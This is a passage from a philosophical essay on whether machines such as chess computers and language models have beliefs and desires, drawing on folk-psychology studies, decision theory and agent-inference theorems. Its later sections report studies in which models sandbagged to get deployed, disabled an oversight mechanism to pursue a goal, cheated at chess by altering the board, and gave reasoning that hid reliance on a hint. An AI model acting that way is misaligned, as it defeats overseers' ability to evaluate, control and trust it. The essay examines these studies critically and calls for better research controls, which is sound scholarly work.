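Other researchers study the explanations people give instead of asking them what they think is real. Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle compared explanations of robot and human behaviour. Thellman and de Graaf write in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* that the evidence suggests people spontaneously use the same tools for both. They can cite a cause or a reason, choose a belief or a desire as the reason, and include or leave out words such as "thinks" and "wants". For example, saying that a chess computer "moved the knight because the queen was in danger" gives a reason without saying that the computer believed anything.

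Thellman et al. (2017), in *The Intentional Stance toward Robots*, got a similar result when they showed 90 people eight kinds of behaviour by either a person or a humanoid robot. Participants judged the two in substantially similar ways, which counts against the idea that people use a separate, purely mechanical vocabulary for machines. It doesn't show that they think the robot's reasons are real, since they might explain a cartoon character's behaviour in the same way.

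People sometimes ascribe elaborate beliefs to robots. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which a person tries to deceive a robot called Pepper by moving a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while the robot looks away. Nineteen per cent explained the robot's behaviour by saying that it believed the person was deceiving it. In a later negotiation task, these participants were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot.

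So people who ascribed the belief also treated the robot differently, which suggests that the ascription was more than a figure of speech. Thellman and de Graaf also say that such robots arguably can't represent what other people think. If they are right, on the mechanism condition nearly a fifth of participants ascribed a belief that the robot couldn't have had.

None of these studies measured whether people withdrew what they had said about a particular robot after learning how it works. A study that did would test step 1 more directly. Suppose three groups watch the same chess computer play. Researchers tell the first group that it represents possible positions and avoids those in which it loses its queen, tell the second that it plays every move from a stored list, and tell the third nothing. If the mechanism condition is part of the ordinary concept, people in the second group should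 tend to say that the computer never wanted to protect its queen. The third group would test Searle's suggestion that people are entitled to ascribe mental states to a robot until they learn that it has the wrong mechanism. If he has described ordinary practice correctly, this group should say that the computer wanted to protect its queen about as readily as the first group does.

### Do people treat beliefs as inner causes?

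The experiment would still leave open what people think a belief does. Curry (2018) argues in *Beliefs as inner causes* that there is no good evidence that ordinary people think of beliefs as inner causes of behaviour. He traces the assumption to an argument that Donald Davidson published in 1963. The argument is roughly that people explain behaviour by citing beliefs, and only a cause of behaviour can explain it, so people must think of beliefs as causes. Curry says that psychologists often cite Davidson for this conclusion without testing it. Philosophers rely on it too, including Fodor in arguing that beliefs exist and Paul Churchland in arguing that they don't.

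Curry's objection depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause. A *dependence* cause is something without which the behaviour wouldn't have happened, and almost everyone agrees that beliefs are causes in this sense. A *producing* cause is part of the mechanism that brings the behaviour about. Curry's young niece freely confesses to her mother that she did something wrong, because she believes that her mother loves her unconditionally. She wouldn't have confessed without that belief, so it is a dependence cause. But Curry thinks we can explain the confession without assuming anything about a mechanism. The girl tells her mother about everything important, feels safe with her and expects forgiveness, and the confession makes sense as part of this pattern.

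He takes this view of belief from Gilbert Ryle, a forerunner of Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism, and argues that recent experiments on how people explain behaviour fit it better than Davidson's. The best-known earlier experiments don't settle the matter. They show that by about the age of four, most children can explicitly distinguish what they know to be true from what someone else falsely believes, but a child can do this without any opinion about what inside the other person produces her actions.

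Curry also warns, following Dennett, that people's skill in understanding one another (their *craft*) may differ from the *theory* they offer when asked about it. Many people may well say that beliefs are parts of a mental machine, but that wouldn't show that they rely on this idea when they explain what a friend did. Any questionnaire about robots' minds may therefore record only the theory.

His case is stronger as a criticism than as a positive account. A lack of evidence that people treat beliefs as producing causes is not evidence that they don't, and he accepts that an explanation in terms of belief may sometimes point indirectly to an inner event, such as noticing something. But his distinction weakens the support that the word "because" gives to step 1. The mechanism condition requires internal states that *produce* the behaviour, but the player may mean only that the knight would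 have stayed where it was if the computer hadn't wanted to protect its queen, much as McCarthy proposed.

Even this weaker claim has some implications for what is inside the machine. If two chess computers reach the same position through the same game, and neither chooses at random, they can make different moves only if something inside them differs. But that difference need not be a separate state about the queen, so this is far less than Fodor required.

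### Putting an understanding of others into words

Komorowska-Mach, in *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, defends a position between Curry's and Fodor's. She thinks that people refer to real inner causes when they talk about beliefs, but that they need not suppose there is a separate cause for each belief. She is responding to Krzysztof Posłajko, who denies that beliefs are real but thinks ordinary speakers treat them as concrete causes.

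She distinguishes three levels of folk psychology. The first is a largely non-verbal grasp of someone's situation, which combines what he can see, what he is after and how he feels. At the second level, people put this understanding into words. A speaker may describe one part of it by saying "he believes that they do not know he cheated", and another by saying that he is nervous. The two sentences make it look as though the speaker had noticed two separate things inside him, a belief and an emotion. At the third level, philosophers take such sentences at face value and conclude that ordinary people believe in inner objects called beliefs.

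Komorowska-Mach points out that people never ask exactly how many beliefs someone has about a subject, which would be odd if they thought of beliefs as separate objects. She also cites work on infants, who keep track of what a person is reaching for before there is evidence that they separate beliefs from desires. Finally, she cites reports of communities whose members get on well without words for "belief" or "desire". If those reports are right, it is risky to draw conclusions about "the" ordinary concept of belief from a survey in one language. None of this shows that adults who have the words think of beliefs in the same loose way, and she presents her account as plausible, not established.

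Komorowska-Mach's main analogy is with the weather. Someone who says that branches are breaking because it is windy refers to something real that breaks them, without supposing there is an object called windiness. "Windy" is partly a placeholder for whatever moves the trees and chills the speaker's face. She suggests that someone who says a moth believes a light bulb is the moon is likewise pointing to whatever organisation inside the moth guides its flight. She says the same of talk about the beliefs of language models.

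On this reading, the designer who said that a rival chess program thinks it should get its queen out early could have been right, even though nothing in the program had that meaning. He was referring to whatever in the program brings the queen out. But a placeholder can fail to apply. If a film crew's fan is moving the branches, someone who says it's a windy day is mistaken, even if she knows nothing about what causes wind. So the analogy is compatible with a mild condition on mechanism that excludes some causes of behaviour, as Block's did, without requiring one inner state for each belief.

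Komorowska-Mach also uses her distinction against the argument that folk psychology is too successful to be false. She credits the success to the non-verbal skill, and thinks beliefs appear as separate items only when people talk and philosophers interpret what they say. Her reply is less convincing for Fodor's example of the stranger who meets him at a distant airport. The stranger knows when to be there only because Fodor named a flight, so the stranger's prediction seems to depend on the kind of content that a sentence expresses.

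### Why a majority would not settle the matter

If a much larger survey found that nearly everyone thinks a belief must be an inner cause, that would support the claim that ordinary speakers accept the mechanism condition. But those speakers could be wrong about what beliefs are. Scientists once thought of atoms as indivisible, and when physicists split them, they concluded that atoms have parts, not that atoms had never existed. Similarly, we might discover that no single inner state produces the behavior of someone who believes it is raining, and still say that she believes it.

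The opposite result wouldn't settle the question either. Whether a machine believes or wants something could depend on its mechanism even if most speakers had never thought about mechanisms, just as whether a liquid is water depends on whether it is H₂O, even for speakers who know no chemistry. The player can tell a researcher what she meant when she said that the computer wants to protect its queen, but her explanation doesn't establish whether the computer wants to protect it.

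## What can be proved about internal states from behaviour alone

The player can see only the moves of a sealed computer, and according to step 2 of the argument, they aren't enough to find out whether her remark is true. But a short calculation shows that she can be confident of some things without opening the case.

Suppose she starts out sceptical and gives a probability of 0.01 to the hypothesis that the computer has the right kind of mechanism. She thinks that a computer with such a mechanism would play as this one has with a probability of 0.5, and that a computer without one would do so with a probability of 0.001. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives her new probability:

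(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.005 ÷ 0.00599 ≈ 0.83

Her confidence has risen from 1 per cent to 83 per cent, though she has learned nothing about how the computer works. So not knowing the mechanism doesn't by itself prevent confirmation, which depends on how probable the moves would be under rival mechanisms.

Her result depends mostly on the figure of 0.001, and it is hard to know where she would get it. It is an average over all the wrong mechanisms, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose that most of them could never play like this, and that a few play exactly as the right kind would. Then in choosing 0.001 she assumes that these few imitators make up one five-hundredth of the total probability of the wrong mechanisms. If they make up one-fiftieth instead, the average rises to 0.01 and her final probability falls to about 0.34. As with the three machines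 that might have been in the case, more games won't help her tell the imitators from the right kind.

So she needs to know which imitators are possible and whether any experiment would expose them. Mathematicians have proved several theorems about this.

### Boxes with a limited number of states

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore studied an experimenter who can press the buttons on a box and watch its output but can't look inside. The box has a finite number of internal states. Its current state determines its output, and its current state and the button pressed determine its next state. Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify the machine among all possible ones, because some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in a further experiment.

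A box might have one button and a green lamp that either stays green forever or turns red at the thousandth press. After 999 presses, an observer can't tell which kind of box it is, because both would have behaved identically. If she presses once more and the lamp stays green, it might still turn red at press 1,001. In general, for any number of presses, there is a possible box whose behaviour changes only after more presses than that.

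But to change at step *k*, a box has to count presses, which takes internal states. A lamp that turns red at the thousandth press needs 1,001 states, one for each number of presses from 0 to 1,000. If the experimenter knows that the box has at most 1,000 states and sees that the lamp is still green after 999 presses, they can conclude that it will stay green forever. Moore proved that knowing such a limit makes a finite experiment sufficient for more complicated boxes too, as long as the box can get from any of its states to any other.

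The experiment can be very long, though. Suppose a box has two buttons and opens only after one particular sequence of 20 presses. It needs just 21 states, but there are about a million possible sequences, and she may have to try nearly all of them. An ordinary computer with a gigabyte of memory can be in 2 to the power 8,000,000,000 states. She knows that the number of states is limited, but she can't make use of that limit. Shieber's calculation of the size of the look-up machine was more useful because he needed to rule out only one kind of mechanism and could do it with randomly chosen tests.

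Suppose she learned what the box would do after every possible sequence of presses. By another of Moore's results, she could then identify the smallest machine that behaves that way, which is unique apart from the labels on its states. She still wouldn't know whether that machine is the one in the box. For example, a lamp that is on after an odd number of presses and off after an even number needs only two states. A box that counts "0, 1, 2, 3" and starts again, with its lamp on at 1 and 3, has four states and behaves identically. One press and three presses leave this box in different states, but they leave the two-state machine in the same state. McDermott's model of Aunt Bertha and the gigantic list he derived from it are related in the same way, since over an hour they have the same smallest machine.

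She can still learn something about the inside from the smallest machine. Any box that behaves this way must have at least as many states as that machine, and it must be in different states after one press and after two. So if she knew the behaviour completely, she would know which differences between histories the box has to keep track of, but not how it does so or what else it keeps track of.

### Reading beliefs and desires from choices

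Moore's theorems are about states in general. Decision theorists have proved *representation theorems* about probabilities and utilities, the numerical counterparts of beliefs and desires. The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known one in the 1950s. It applies to anyone whose preferences among possible acts satisfy certain axioms. For example, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Savage proved that such a person chooses as if she assigned a probability to each way the world might be and a utility to each outcome, and then picked the act with the highest *expected utility*. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

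In Savage's framework, a person's preferences determine unique probabilities, and utilities that are unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. It therefore seems possible to infer beliefs and desires from behaviour. For example, if Ruth is indifferent between winning £10 if it rains and winning £10 if it stays dry, she gives rain a probability of one half.

That inference assumes that £10 is worth as much to her in the rain as in dry weather. Without such an assumption, we can interpret her choice about the umbrella in more than one way:

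| Interpretation | Probability of rain, dry | Utility of umbrella in rain, dry | Utility of no umbrella in rain, dry | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 6, 4 | 0, 8 | 5 and 4 |
| B | 0.25, 0.75 | 12, 8/3 | 0, 16/3 | 5 and 4 |

On interpretation A, the umbrella is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 to her, and going without is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4. On interpretation B, the umbrella is worth 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 8/3 = 3 + 2 = 5, and going without is worth 0.75 × 16/3 = 4. Either way she takes the umbrella. Interpretation B halves the probability of rain and doubles every utility that depends on it, so each product of probability and utility stays the same. This rescaling works for any number of acts and for any probabilities above zero.

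Watching how she responds to new evidence doesn't help either. Suppose she hears a forecast of rain that is three times as likely on rainy days as on dry ones. Under both interpretations, the forecast triples the weight she gives to rain, so they still predict the same actions. The same problem arises for the chess computer, which may make the same moves whether it thinks an attack on its queen is fairly likely and moderately bad or unlikely and disastrous.

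Here there is a continuous range of good rival interpretations, whereas McCarthy hoped they would be as rare as rival solutions to a cryptogram. We could ask Ruth how likely she thinks rain is. Her answer would be good evidence if she is sincere and understands the question, but those assumptions need support of their own.

Lyle Zynda raised a different objection in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), which is that the preferences in these theorems also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we assume that people maximise expected utility. For instance, we could measure Ruth's beliefs on a scale from 1 to 10 by multiplying each probability by nine and adding one. If she thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, each gets 5.5, which makes 11, but the certainty that one or the other will happen gets only 10. If we also change the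 rule for combining beliefs with utilities, so that it subtracts one from each belief and divides by nine before multiplying, it predicts exactly the same choices. Her preferences therefore don't show that she really has probabilities in her head.

Elliott's *Realism and representations in decision theory* examines whether such alternatives are different psychological models or just different notation for one. The 1-to-10 scale looks like mere notation, since anyone can convert it back, just as they can convert Fahrenheit to Celsius. But the two interpretations of Ruth seem to be different models, because on one she thinks rain is as likely as not, and on the other she thinks it will probably stay dry.

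In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg reject the claim that representation theorems establish what degrees of belief and utilities are. One difficulty is that real people's preferences often violate the axioms, so strictly speaking the theorems don't apply to them. Where the axioms do hold, the theorems prove that someone's choices fit a certain pattern. That may be enough for an interpretationist such as Dennett, but someone who accepts the mechanism condition still has to find out what produces the pattern.

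### Goals and ways of pursuing them

On both interpretations, Ruth at least chose well given her own beliefs and desires. If an agent may also plan badly, there are many more rival interpretations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved some results about this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, where they asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them, given that people make systematic mistakes.

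Suppose an observer models a person as having a *reward function* and a *planner*. Her reward function rates how good each action is in each situation. Her planner, which includes all her biases and errors, turns a reward function into a *policy*, a rule that specifies what she does in every situation. The observer already knows her whole policy and how the world works, so he would learn nothing by watching her for longer. His task is to infer the reward function and the planner from the policy.

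Without further assumptions this is impossible, because any reward function fits any policy. The proof takes one line, since for every policy there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy regardless. Applied to the chess computer, this and two similarly cheap constructions give three odd interpretations:

- It wants nothing at all, and its planner makes these moves whatever it is given to want.
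- It wants, in each position, to make exactly the move that it does make, and it plans perfectly.
- It wants above all to avoid making those moves, and its planner always picks the action that it likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest interpretation favours the three odd ones, which most people would reject as absurdly contrived, over a reasonable one. They measure an interpretation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying an interpretation's planner to its reward function gives the policy, so no interpretation can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three odd interpretations are nearly that simple, because each can be built from the policy with a few extra instructions. A reasonable interpretation has to separate what the person wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it, which they expect to make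 it more complicated.

They also show that every reasonable interpretation has a mirror image of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the opposite of everything she seems to want and plans exactly backwards. The results about simplicity are only semi-formal, because they depend on a "reasonable" choice of programming language, and there is no generally accepted definition of "reasonable" here.

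Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern also counts against some of these interpretations. Nobody could use the second one to predict the computer's next move, because they would need to know the move already to say what the computer wants. An interpretation such as "it wants to win and looks three moves ahead" lets an observer who has seen only some of the moves predict others. The mirror image also passes this test, since it predicts every move that the ordinary interpretation does, but it may not be a real rival. A programmer can write a chess program to maximise a score or to minimise a penalty, which differ only in sign, and nobody would say that one program wants to win and the other wants to lose.

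The difference is real in less exotic cases. A man who buys a lottery ticket every week may enjoy the gamble, or he may overestimate his chance of winning. Both explanations fit his purchases, but they give a friend different reasons to interfere. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that she can't derive from observation. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. The shared assumptions seem to work fairly well when people interpret one another, but it is less clear that they would suit a machine with an unfamiliar design.

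### What a competent agent must have learned

Some results are more encouraging. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can work out how an agent's environment behaves from the agent's choices, provided that she gives the agent its goals and assumes it is good at achieving them. These assumptions avoid the problem of unknown goals and unknown planners.

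The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can fully observe, and the agent has at least two possible actions. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent's goal is to complete a sequence of sub-goals in order, or any one of several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

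Two numbers describe the agent's competence. The first, *n*, is the length of the longest sequence it can handle. The second, δ, is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent achieves every goal of length up to *n* with at least 90 per cent of the best possible probability. Apart from this, the theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it was trained.

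A *world model* here is a set of estimates of the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. If the true probability of a certain transition is *P*, the observer can recover an estimate from the agent's policy with an error no greater than

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, an observer offers the agent either-or choices. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door, and each push opens it with probability 0.7. The observer gives the robot a choice of two goals. It can turn left and then open the door at most 50 times in 100 pushes, or turn right and then open it more than 50 times. A competent robot turns right. If she repeats the offer with 90 in place of 50, it turns left. By trying other numbers, she finds that the robot switches at about 70, so she can estimate the probability at 0.7 without pushing the door herself.

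With *P* = 0.7 and *n* = 101, the formula limits the error to about 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.09 for one that succeeds half as often as the best possible. The limit shrinks as goals get longer, so even an unreliable agent must be well informed if it can handle very long ones. For rare events, the limit can be too loose to be useful. If *P* is one in a thousand and *n* is still 101, the permitted error is more than four times *P*, so the agent may know nothing about the event. Richens and colleagues also prove that when an agent's goals all concern the very next step, even optimal choices may put no informative limit on any single transition probability.

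In a test on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a simplified version of the procedure recovered a model with low average error, even though each agent broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The error fell as the goals got longer, much as the formula predicts. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on near-perfect competence, although the environment was tiny.

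The theorem covers only agents that observe their whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to remove this restriction. The theorem also assumes that the observer can choose the agent's goals, which is a bigger obstacle for the chess player. Her computer only ever plays to win, so she can't have it choose between losing a bishop and trapping its own king to see which is easier for it.

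### Predicting the same agent somewhere new

An observer might only watch what an agent normally does and infer its beliefs from that. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far this approach can go. They assume that the agent has a model of what causes what, that it chooses the action that is best according to that model, and that the observer knows what it is trying to maximise. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model is right about the effects of every available decision in the environment where the observer has watched it. They then ask what the agent will do when conditions change.

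In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Forty per cent of the patients already have improved blood pressure. The hospital then starts seeing patients who take a second drug that gives everyone the improved blood pressure. Two causal models fit everything the observer has seen, but they disagree about the new patients:

| Treatment | Recovery observed so far | Recovery with second drug, model 1 | Recovery with second drug, model 2 |
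|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The models make the same predictions for the patients whose blood pressure was already improved. They differ on the other 60 per cent, because nobody has seen how either treatment would work on those patients if their blood pressure were improved. An AI with model 1 will choose treatment 1 and an AI with model 2 will choose treatment 0, but we can't tell from an AI's past behaviour which model it has.

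Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when the observer can rule out a decision after a change of this kind. In the simplest case, she assumes that one treatment fails every patient she has no relevant data about and that the other cures all those patients. If the first treatment still comes out ahead, the AI won't choose the second. Here treatment 1 cures at least 40 per cent and treatment 0 at most 80 per cent, so she can't rule out treatment 0. If blood pressure had already improved in 90 per cent of patients, she would have had far fewer unknown cases and might well have been able to rule it out. When she can't rule out a decision, there are always two models that fit the same behaviour and lead to opposite choices.

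Data from several environments narrows the possibilities. But if the AI learns that something has changed and the observer doesn't know how, she can't rule out any decision it might make, however long she has watched. She also can't determine some of the AI's beliefs about the original environment from its behaviour. Suppose that 70 per cent of the patients in one group recover. The AI may believe that if those same patients had belonged to another group, none of them would have recovered, or that all of them would have. Its behaviour is compatible with either belief, so she can't tell whether it thinks its decisions are fair.

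These limits are consistent with the result about world models. Richens and colleagues recover the probability that one state follows another, and they point out that these probabilities don't always determine which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. An agent needs to know more to cope with a changed environment than to pursue new goals in a familiar one.

### Is the recovered model inside the agent?

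*General agents contain world models* shows that someone could calculate a world model from an agent's policy. This is a weaker result than the title suggests, because the observer hasn't found a model inside the agent. Richens and colleagues call learning such a policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. They add that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan, and that it supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

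The robot's policy determines the figure of 0.7 for the door, but the robot may not store that figure in any single place. It might have 100 separate rules, one for each possible number in the offer, that determine whether it turns left or right. A printed tide table is similar. An astronomer could work out a good deal about the moon's motion from the times of high water, but the table has no entry for the moon, and nobody needs to think about the moon to look up a time.

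The observer gets the figure of 0.7 by comparing how the robot would respond to many different offers, most of which may never be made, so the figure describes the robot's dispositions. Schwitzgebel could accept it as part of the case that the robot believes the door usually opens. Fodor's theory requires tokenings, and the figure would be evidence of a tokening only if a robot without one would be unlikely to respond in this way.

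A hundred rules are enough for one door, but an agent that can handle every combination of long goals in a large environment would need an enormous number of them. Such an agent is therefore unlikely to rely on a list of rules, though the theorem doesn't show this. As with Block's list of conversations, a real machine would have to use a more compact method. It might store the probabilities themselves, or remember past attempts and compare them with the present case. In either case, some of its internal states carry information about the door and affect what it does, which satisfies the weak version of the mechanism condition. The stronger versions also require particular kinds of state, and the robot's choices don't show which kinds it has.

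The theorem gives even less support to the player's claim that the computer *wants* to protect its queen. In the robot's case, the observer supplies the goal and assumes that the robot pursues it competently. If she doubts either the goal or the competence, she again faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which the same policy fits any goal.

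## Behavioural tests of belief and desire in language models

The player can't ask the sealed computer why it moved its knight back. If she played against a chatbot, she could ask, and it might reply that it had noticed its queen was threatened and wanted to protect it. Such an answer from a person would be some of the best evidence of belief and desire she could get, but it is weaker evidence from a language model because of how the model learned to give it.

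### Learning to continue human text

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To train it, developers give it the beginning of an existing text and adjust its weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, uses the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* as an example. After "unhappy in its own", a trained model will give a high probability to "way". In a second phase of training, people or other AI systems rate the model's replies, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated replies more likely.

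The developers choose the task and the method of adjustment, but nobody writes the procedure that the model ends up following. The developers can therefore read every weight and still learn little about the algorithm, so step 3 of the argument is close to true of machines that people talk to every day.

The training also makes step 2 more plausible. Human writing is full of people stating what they believe and want, so a model that continues such writing well will produce similar statements whether or not it believes or wants anything. How confident the player should be about her computer depended on what share of the wrong mechanisms were good imitators, and the developers of language models have selected for imitation.

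Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober base their *mimicry argument* on this point. A wasp's stripes warn birds that it can sting. Some harmless flies have similar stripes because birds mistake them for wasps. Anyone who knows this about a fly can't treat its stripes as evidence that it can sting. Schwitzgebel and Pober apply the same reasoning to robots designed to show the outward signs of consciousness. They conclude that these signs no longer justify assuming that such robots are conscious, not that the robots lack consciousness.

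*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) replies that if an AI system behaved just like a person in every interaction, anyone who stayed agnostic about its consciousness would have to be agnostic about other people's too. Steps 5 and 6 move from machines to people in a similar way. But the mimicry argument gives a reason to treat the two cases differently, since nobody designed human beings to resemble another creature that was already conscious.

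The argument applies less well to belief. A model may be able to produce the words "that hurts" without any pain, just as a fly can have stripes without a sting. But a model that answers thousands of new questions about geography as a well-informed person would must have internal states that carry information about where places are. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict the next word. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, allows that the mechanisms behind an AI agent's mimicry might prove functionally equivalent to those behind human behaviour.

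Mimicry does undermine the inference from what a model asserts to what it believes. An actor who could improvise a doctor's answers to any question from the audience would have to know a lot of medicine, but he wouldn't believe that the actress playing his patient had appendicitis. Similarly, if a chatbot plays chess well and says it made a move to protect its queen, its play is better evidence that it represents the board than its explanation is that it wanted to protect the queen.

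### Representations without settled goals

Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question in two. To have beliefs and desires, a model needs internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They take five conditions on representation from the philosophical literature:

- The system has internal states that carry information about the world.
- These states affect what it does.
- They figure in reasoning of the kind folk psychology describes.
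- The relations among them mirror relations among the things they represent.
- They arose through some process of selection, such as evolution.

They judge that language models meet all five, counting training as a kind of selection. Much of their evidence comes from inside the models, but some is behavioural. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested GPT-3, an early model trained only on text, on grids of 0s containing a single 1. They showed it a few grids with the position of the 1 labelled, for example as "left" or "north", and asked it to label new ones. It could label grids of different sizes and, after examples of only northerly and easterly positions, could label southerly and westerly ones. It also adapted when Patel and Pavlick rotated the grids so that the labels no longer matched ordinary usage.

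The rotated grids are the most informative part of the experiment, because remembered phrases about left and right would have given the wrong answers. The experiment suggests that GPT-3 had some internal arrangement of the directions that it could connect to a new scheme. It doesn't fully settle what the states in that arrangement are about, because different sets of things can share one structure, as Goldstein and Levinstein say of structural evidence in general.

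They are much less sure about dispositions to act. Most chatbots only produce text, but this isn't a serious obstacle, since a person who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs and desires. It is harder to tell whether producing the text amounts to pursuing a goal. They cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, neither gets anything. ChatGPT running on an older model tended to make a more generous offer if it had earlier played the responder. With GPT-4, its offer stayed the same, but it asked for less as a responder if it had earlier been the proposer.

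Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that the models can use game theory to deal with other agents. That seems generous, because any earlier text can change what a model writes next, and a change in its offer doesn't show that it was trying to get more money.

Coding agents are better evidence. These are language models with access to tools such as code editors and web browsers, and they can break a task into parts, write a program, test it and try again when a plan fails. In the 2026 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein say it is natural to describe this in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, but they list three complications:

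- The user sets the agent's goal.
- Each session starts without any memory of earlier ones.
- Training seems to produce a patchwork of competing tendencies that depend on the wording of the prompt, not a unified set of goals.

A defender of the agents could reasonably give the first two complications little weight. An employee can want to finish a report only because her manager asked for it, and someone with severe amnesia can believe that it is raining. The third is more damaging, because a patchwork may not contain the stable pattern that Dennett's theory requires.

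### Asking the same thing in different words

A person who believes that a bridge is unsafe will usually give consistent answers whether she is asked if it is safe or dangerous, and she won't drive over it. But a small change in a question can make a language model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires, and it is a problem for followers of both Fodor and Dennett. If an internal state guides behaviour under one wording but not another, it is doubtful that the state plays the role of a belief.

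One of the two replies they suggest is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so a session about poetry and a session about chess involve agents with different desires. This explains differences between tasks, but not differences caused by wording. If two sessions differ only in how the user phrased one question, it is odd to attribute the different answers to two agents with different opinions.

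The other reply is that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe to achieve it. But a desire to please could explain almost any answer, much as Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function can fit any policy. The hypothesis is therefore useful only if it makes predictions. For instance, a model that wants to please should change its answer when the user reveals which answer she hopes for, but not when she reorders the options.

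Some models are more unstable than others. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the answers of highly capable models were much more coherent than those of weaker ones, so the objection from instability may weaken as models improve. But a model could also give consistent answers because it has learned that people do, and the experiment tested judgements about facts, not what models want.

Other experiments compare what a model writes about its reasoning with what it does. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) review several in *Lessons from a Chimp*. In one, researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the right answer, such as a note of someone's previous answer. The hint often made a model switch to the suggested answer, but the reasoning the model wrote before answering mentioned relying on the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases.

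Some researchers read this as evidence that the model is trying to deceive. That would require the model to know why it answered as it did and to want to hide the reason. A simpler reading is that the written reasoning doesn't accurately record the process that produced the answer. Either way, the player shouldn't accept a chatbot's explanation of its move without further evidence.

Another experiment tested what models want. Researchers told a model that its goal was to advance human progress through mathematical research, and in one condition added that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model did worse in that condition, and it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The comparison shows that the added information affected its performance, and its written reasoning is consistent with that. But the researchers had supplied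 both the goal and the reason for failing. The model may have wanted to be deployed, or it may have produced the continuation that the set-up most strongly suggested.

### The chimpanzee and the prompt

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare such studies to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They focus on research into *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't share.

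The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers thought she had invented a new phrase. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had similar hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, but he recorded every session and counted the signs. The videos showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right ones. Terrace also considered that Nim might have produced long strings of signs simply because he had learned that signing at random for long enough brought food or tickles. Most other researchers had never ruled this out.

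The same thing had happened with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping its hoof. The horse was responding to a breath that its trainer let out at the right moment without realising it.

In research on scheming, the prompt may cue the behaviour, as a trainer might. In one study, researchers gave models a goal such as making public transport more efficient, told them that nothing else mattered, and then let them find out that their developers wanted something different. Some of the models disabled an oversight mechanism to achieve the goal. A reader told only that a model deceived its developers to get what it wanted won't picture a model following an emphatic instruction. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to rely less on anecdotes, include proper control conditions, say what would count as evidence, and avoid mentalistic language that they haven't justified.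 They want better methods because they take seriously the risk that AI systems are scheming.

Researchers told AI agents to beat a powerful chess program, and the agents occasionally cheated by altering the position on the board, especially after being told that they couldn't win by normal play. The agents may have wanted to win badly enough to cheat, or they may have been responding to the wording of the prompt. A control condition would ask for a good game instead of a win, or leave out the remark about normal play. If the agents cheated just as often, the wording would be a poor explanation, and a better one would be that they already had a goal of winning.

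Controls of this kind matter for step 2 because they can give evidence against a particular wrong mechanism without anyone looking inside. Nobody had to examine Clever Hans's brain to learn that the horse wasn't doing arithmetic. But Terrace and the people who exposed Hans had a specific rival explanation to test. The hypothesis that a model imitates people is harder to control for, because a good enough imitation of someone with a goal would also act consistently with that goal under most changes of wording.

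### "It only predicts the next word"

Some critics think this testing is unnecessary. They argue that we already know language models predict text, so we do not need to credit them with beliefs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has called the models little more than "autocomplete on steroids".

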